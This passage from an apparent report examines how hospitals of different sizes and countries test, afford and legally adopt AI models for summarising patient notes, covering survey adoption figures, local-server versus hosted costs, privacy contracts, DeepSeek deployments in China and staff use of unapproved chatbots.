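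A small test can miss a serious problem, because a model that passes all of n independent trials could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. If it handles 50 sensitive notes without a failure, the rate could still be 6%, and the engineer would need about 300 such notes to lower that limit to 1%. Fictional notes are easy enough to produce to make this practical, but a doctor should read a sample of the summaries, since an automatic check could miss one that replaces the overdose with a vague phrase.

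The hospital should repeat the checks whenever it fine-tunes or compresses the local model, changes the instructions or installs a new version. It should also check the hosted model on a regular schedule, perhaps once a month, because the provider can change its filters without changing the model's name.

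## Which institutions can use which models

The American hospital in the running example has an engineer, two doctors with time to grade summaries and someone who can negotiate a BAA. Many institutions under the same privacy laws have none of these. The table is a rough guide to the options four kinds of institution have for summarising their notes with an AI model.

| Institution | By contract | On its own machines | Its own testing |
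|---|---|---|---|
| Large teaching hospital | Leading hosted models, sometimes on special terms | A very large open-weight model, compressed | Several models on hundreds of real notes |
| Community hospital | Mostly what its record-system vendor offers | A model with about 30 billion parameters on one GPU | One or two models, if doctors can spare the time |
| Small practice or dental school | Products that come with a standard BAA | Nothing at many practices; a small fine-tuned model at a school | Spot checks at a practice; a proper test at a school |
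| Public hospital in a lower-income country | Hosted models, if national law lets the notes leave the country | A small model, if the power supply is reliable | Spot checks, often in a language the model knows less well |

Large hospitals can sometimes negotiate terms that smaller ones can't. Sheba Medical Center in Israel became OpenAI's first hospital partner outside the United States in July 2026. PYMNTS's *Hospitals Follow Banks’ Playbook for Taming Generic AI* (2026) reports that Sheba will add its own clinical protocols to OpenAI's platform and get early access to new models for research. Sheba could therefore test a model before a community hospital can buy it.

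Even a dental school can adapt and test an AI model on patient notes. In *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction*, Chuang, Mody and colleagues (2026) used small open-weight models to find 19 kinds of detail in dental notes. Each model wrote and revised its own instructions, so no notes went to an outside company. After further training on 200 notes, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters was tested on 1,000 others and scored 0.864 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed and false answers. But four dentists had to label the training notes over four rounds, and the team worked at a large university health centre. A practice with two dentists could download the same model but would struggle to repeat the test.

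A public hospital in Kenya is subject to Kenyan data protection law, not HIPAA. None of OpenAI's ten storage regions is in Africa, so the hospital's notes would have to leave the continent if it used OpenAI. A public hospital in India could have OpenAI store its notes in India but not process them there. Either hospital could run a small open-weight model without sending notes abroad, but it would have to import the GPU and find someone to maintain it.

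### Who uses AI, and who tests it

Two analyses of the American Hospital Association's 2024 technology survey show how much adoption varies. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) covers predictive AI, such as software that estimates a patient's risk of readmission. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) covers language models built into hospitals' record systems. The two middle columns below give the share of hospitals using predictive AI that had tested most or all of their models on their own data.

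| Type of hospital | Uses predictive AI | Tests it for accuracy | Tests it for bias | Uses generative AI in its record system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 16.3% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 38.5% |
| Under 100 beds | 59% | 65% | 52% | 26.8% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 74% | 61% | 42.4% |
| Rural | 56% | 60% | 50% | 25.4% |
| Urban | 81% | 75% | 61% | 35.5% |

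Independent hospitals are less likely than hospitals in a system to use predictive AI, and those that use it are less likely to test it. Multiplying the first two columns suggests that about 15% of all independent hospitals use predictive AI and test most of it for accuracy, compared with about 65% of hospitals in a system.

The gap in testing between system and independent hospitals grew between 2023 and 2024. Among hospitals using predictive AI, the share that tested most of their models for accuracy rose from 66% to 76% for system hospitals but fell from 44% to 41% for independent ones. The gap in adoption stayed at about 50 percentage points.

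Hospitals that test thoroughly may also adopt new tools later. Everson and colleagues compared hospitals that already used generative AI with those that planned to within a year. Hospitals that tested most of their predictive models for accuracy and bias and monitored them afterwards were 12 percentage points less likely to be current users than hospitals that did only one of these. They may have been waiting for better evidence, but the survey can't confirm this.

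Generative AI has spread quickly since then. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of hospitals used it in 2025. They compare this with 32% in 2024, which exaggerates the growth because the 2024 figure counted only tools built into record systems. The comparable figure for 2025 is 61%, still almost double.

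In 2025, 73% of hospitals used AI to write notes from recorded conversations between doctors and patients, which was the most common use. Only 26% used it to summarise charts when patients moved between care settings, the use closest to the engineer's tool.

All these figures come from voluntary surveys that just over half of hospitals answered. The figures don't separate open-weight from hosted models, and those on testing cover only predictive AI, so they can't show how many hospitals have tested a language model on their own notes.

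### What a local server costs compared with hosted fees

GPT-4o cost 1.5 cents per note in Naemi and Sahafi's 2025 study. At that rate, a hospital summarising 50,000 notes a year would pay $750 a year in hosted fees.

*Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates the yearly cost of running DeepSeek locally in China in early 2025. The full model, with 671 billion parameters on eight GPUs, costs at least 2 million yuan. A 32-billion-parameter version on one GPU costs 100,000 to 300,000 yuan. The table uses the midpoint of that range and converts yuan at 7.25 to the dollar.

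Lv and colleagues list these costs beside the hardware requirements, so the estimates probably leave out staff and electricity. The table adds assumed costs for both, based on half an engineer's time at $75,000 and electricity at 13 cents per kilowatt-hour for a constant load of 6 kilowatts with eight GPUs or 0.6 kilowatts with one.

| Yearly cost | Eight GPUs | One GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | $276,000 | $28,000 |
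| Electricity | $7,000 | $1,000 |
| Staff | $75,000 | $75,000 |
| Total | $358,000 | $104,000 |
| Cost per note at 50,000 notes | $7.16 | $2.08 |

The hospital breaks even when the hosted fees would equal the cost of the server:

> break-even notes per year = yearly cost of the server ÷ hosted fee per note

For the eight-GPU server, this is $358,000 ÷ $0.015, or about 24 million notes a year. The next table also shows a fee of 15 cents, which a hospital might pay for a more expensive model or much longer records. In the last column, the hospital would need the same engineer for the hosted model, so the staff cost cancels out.

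| Hosted fee per note | Eight GPUs | One GPU | One GPU, no extra staff cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 cents | 23.9 million | 6.9 million | 1.9 million |
| 15 cents | 2.4 million | 690,000 | 190,000 |

Switching to one GPU cuts the break-even volume by about 70%, to 6.9 million notes, which is still far more than one hospital would summarise. Most of the remaining cost pays for the engineer. In a country where half an engineer's time costs $10,000, the single-GPU server would break even at 2.6 million notes.

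A server may also be too slow to reach its break-even volume. At the speed Bonn's radiologists experienced, a note that needs 1,000 tokens takes 40 seconds, so a server handling one note at a time could process about 790,000 a year. Each would cost 45 cents, thirty times the hosted fee. Processing many notes together would help, but Bonn's pilot didn't measure how much.

These sums are approximate, because American hardware prices may differ from Chinese ones and hosted prices change often. Lv and colleagues may also have underestimated the hardware cost of the full model, since they list only 160 GB of GPU memory, less than half of what the model's weights need even at four bits. A higher hardware cost would make the hosted model even cheaper by comparison.

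But if the whole hospital uses the server, the annual cost of $358,000 could be split among 10,000 employees (the number with access at Bonn), which comes to about $36 each. The server could then be cheaper than buying everyone a chat subscription at more than $3 a month, as long as it could handle the load. A small practice has too few employees to spread the cost this way.

A hospital that only wants summaries is therefore unlikely to save money by buying a server. It might still want one for control over its data, or because it can't get a suitable contract.

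### Barriers other than money

A medical practice may have the $75 it would cost to summarise 5,000 notes but be unable to get the business associate agreement (BAA) it needs to send them to a model provider. OpenAI reviews requests for an API BAA individually, and Anthropic's BAA covers chat only for customers on the Enterprise plan. A practice that gets a BAA still has to work out which features it covers. A hospital system has lawyers for this, but at a small practice the job may fall to the office manager.

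Security reviews can be equally demanding. The hospital in Bonn needed five approvals. At a community hospital, one person may be responsible for several of these, which could make approval quicker, but that person may not know how to test whether a model server can leak data.

Running a model locally can also leave the hospital with more of the legal risk. *Medical damage liability risk of medical AI* (Wang and Zhou, 2025) concludes that if a locally installed DeepSeek model contributes to a misdiagnosis in China, the hospital and its doctors are more likely to be liable for negligent care than the developer is for a faulty product. A small clinic would bear the same risk as a large hospital, which can have specialists examine the model first, but would be less able to check it.

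Language also limits the choice of model. *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital*, a study from Lausanne, considered only models with enough French in their training data. It still gave the translation instructions in English, because most models follow English instructions more reliably. French is one of the better-served languages, so a hospital that writes its notes in Swahili or Khmer would probably find fewer suitable small models, and it could learn little about them from published scores on English notes.

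An institution can run a small first check by writing 20 fictional notes in its own language, having the model summarize them, and asking a doctor to read the summaries. Chuang and colleagues' results support testing models on one's own task. The team wrote instructions for dental notes, and models' scores with those instructions predicted final performance better than general-purpose rankings did.

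### Does privacy law cause the inequality?

Privacy law could disadvantage small institutions even though it applies equally to everyone, because much of the compliance work is the same however many notes an institution has. If the legal and security review costs $20,000, that is $4 a note for a practice with 5,000 notes a year and 4 cents a note for a hospital system with 500,000.

Something other than privacy contracts must account for much of the gap in predictive AI use between system and independent hospitals. A record-system vendor already handles PHI, so a hospital should already have a BAA with it and need little new paperwork to use its tools. If contracts were the main cause, the gap should be small for such tools. In 2024, about 80% of the hospitals that used predictive AI got at least some of it from their record-system vendor, and the share was similar for independent and system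 hospitals. Yet system hospitals were more than twice as likely to use predictive AI.

Richwine and colleagues estimated how much adoption in 2025 differed with each of several characteristics, holding the others constant. The table gives these differences in percentage points. Epic is the largest vendor of hospital record systems in the United States. Critical access hospitals are very small and usually remote.

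| Characteristic | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a system, compared with independent | +24.4 | +16.3 |
| Uses Epic, compared with other vendors | +21.0 | +20.2 |
| 400 beds or more, compared with under 100 | +13.8 | +8.6 |
| Operating margin in the top fifth | +12.9 | +10.6 |
| Critical access hospital | −8.2 | No clear difference |
| Area in the most deprived fifth | −6.0 | −5.5 |
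| Urban, compared with rural | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The results for operating margins support the budget explanation. Rural hospitals lag in the raw figures, but location made no clear difference once the analysis accounted for size, wealth, ownership and vendor. A rural hospital that belongs to a wealthy system and uses Epic may therefore be better able to use AI models than an independent hospital in a city.

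The survey didn't measure staffing directly. However, among hospitals that used generative AI, those in hospital systems were 23 percentage points more likely to have developed some of it themselves, which usually takes technical staff. *Telehealth Scale and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Tiers Across Clinical and Operational Domains* also suggests that staffing and infrastructure affect AI use. Hospitals that provided more care remotely tended to use more AI, but the link with clinical AI was weaker at rural hospitals than at city hospitals with similar volumes. The paper concludes that access to AI tools may not be enough without technical staff and the capacity to put the tools to use.

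None of these studies measured legal costs, so they can't show exactly how much privacy law contributes. Part of the advantage of belonging to a system may come from sharing one legal team and one BAA. The Epic effect could come from less paperwork, better products or both.

Privacy rules have a clearer effect on which kind of model a hospital chooses. Lv and colleagues found that every Chinese hospital in their survey that disclosed how it ran DeepSeek ran it locally. They attribute this partly to government policy and partly to the difficulty of removing identifying details from records. Once a hospital has to run its model locally, its budget limits the model's size. Of the six top-ranked hospitals that named a version, five used the full model. Of ten other hospitals, only two did, and the other eight used versions with 32 or 70 billion parameters.

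### What could narrow the gap

#### Tools bundled with record systems

More than 99% of American hospitals had a certified electronic record system by 2024, and the share varied little by hospital size or location, according to Healthcare Innovation's *ONC*, a report on federal data. If every vendor of these systems included a good summariser, a small hospital could use one without negotiating with an AI company.

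So far, hospitals' access to generative AI has depended heavily on their record-system vendor. In 2024, 48.8% of hospitals with Epic used generative AI in their record system, compared with 3.0% of those with CPSI/Evident. Epic's customers are also gaining more choice. *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration* (Bruce, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI's ChatGPT for Healthcare could now connect to Epic.

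Bundling a model with record software makes it easier to use but not necessarily easier to test. Two-thirds of the hospitals that used AI to write discharge summaries for patients in 2025 got that AI only from their record vendor. If the vendor chooses the model and decides when to replace it, the hospital may be unable to compare models or keep the version it tested. Everson and colleagues warn that some hospitals that adopted generative AI quickly may be poorly equipped to oversee it, which makes the vendors' own safety checks more important.

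#### Shared services

Several hospitals could also share a server, an engineer and a set of graded notes. If ten community hospitals split the cost of the eight-GPU server, each would pay about $36,000 a year. They could divide the grading so that each hospital's doctors graded 50 notes instead of 500.

Hospitals that share a model still have privacy work to do. If one hospital ran the model for the other nine, it would be handling PHI on their behalf and would need a BAA with each of them. But the group could write one contract and do one detailed security review, which would most help hospitals without their own lawyers.

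Richwine and colleagues mention two American programmes that could support such work. The federal Rural Health Transformation Program may help rural hospitals build the capacity to use AI, and the Health AI Partnership runs a network for health care organisations adopting AI. Neither guarantees that a hospital will get a shared model, and it is too early to tell whether they will narrow the gap in testing.

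#### DeepSeek in Chinese hospitals

China has seen the fastest known spread of locally run language models in hospitals. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and by early March at least 300 hospitals were using the company's models, according to The Star's *DeepSeek’s AI in hospitals is ‘too fast, too soon’* (2025). The Wire China counted more than 755 hospitals and clinics by May. Wang and Zhou's peer-reviewed article reports that more than 830 hospitals had installed DeepSeek locally by June.

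The counts may not be fully comparable, and Wang and Zhou relied mainly on hospitals' own announcements. A hospital might announce a pilot that few doctors use, or use a model without announcing it. Even so, the figures show that hundreds of hospitals could install an open-weight model within months.

The hospitals that adopted DeepSeek first were mostly large. Of the 830 hospitals, 445 were tertiary, the top level in China's system. Of Lv and colleagues' ten hospitals outside the top 20, eight were tertiary, two were secondary and none were primary. China has tens of thousands of hospitals, so most had not announced an installation. DeepSeek gave many more hospitals access to a capable model, but the early figures don't show that small hospitals were catching up with large ones.

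Hospitals' testing of DeepSeek lagged behind its installation. *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care* (2025) examined public announcements by China's 100 top-ranked hospitals and found 58 DeepSeek installations at 48 of them.

| What the hospital disclosed | Installations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It ran the model privately | 37 | 64% |
| It had assessed the model before use | 21 | 36% |
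| The results of that assessment | 13 | 22% |
| Possible risks and how to deal with them | 5 | 9% |
| How it had done the assessment | 0 | 0% |

Some hospitals may have tested their models without publishing the results. But the most common stated use was helping doctors make diagnoses, where an undetected weakness could harm patients. The review also found 27 published studies of DeepSeek in health care, and none tested a version these hospitals had installed. If leading hospitals publish so little about their tests, a county hospital that installs the same model can't learn much from them.

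### Where staff have no approved tool

A hospital that rejects every hosted model to protect privacy, but offers staff no alternative, may expose more patient data than if it had approved one. Its doctors can still paste patient notes into personal chatbot accounts, which protect the data less than a hosted model under a business associate agreement (BAA) would.

Adoption surveys show little about how often this happens. Richwine and colleagues' data come from hospital managers, who reported what the hospital itself used and may not know about personal accounts. Everson and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 31% of family physicians said they used AI for clerical work, but the figure doesn't separate approved tools from unapproved ones.

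A community hospital could roughly estimate how an approved tool changes staff use of other chatbots by counting connections from its network to well-known chatbot sites before and after it introduces the tool. The count would miss doctors who use their own phones, so the hospital should also run an anonymous staff survey.
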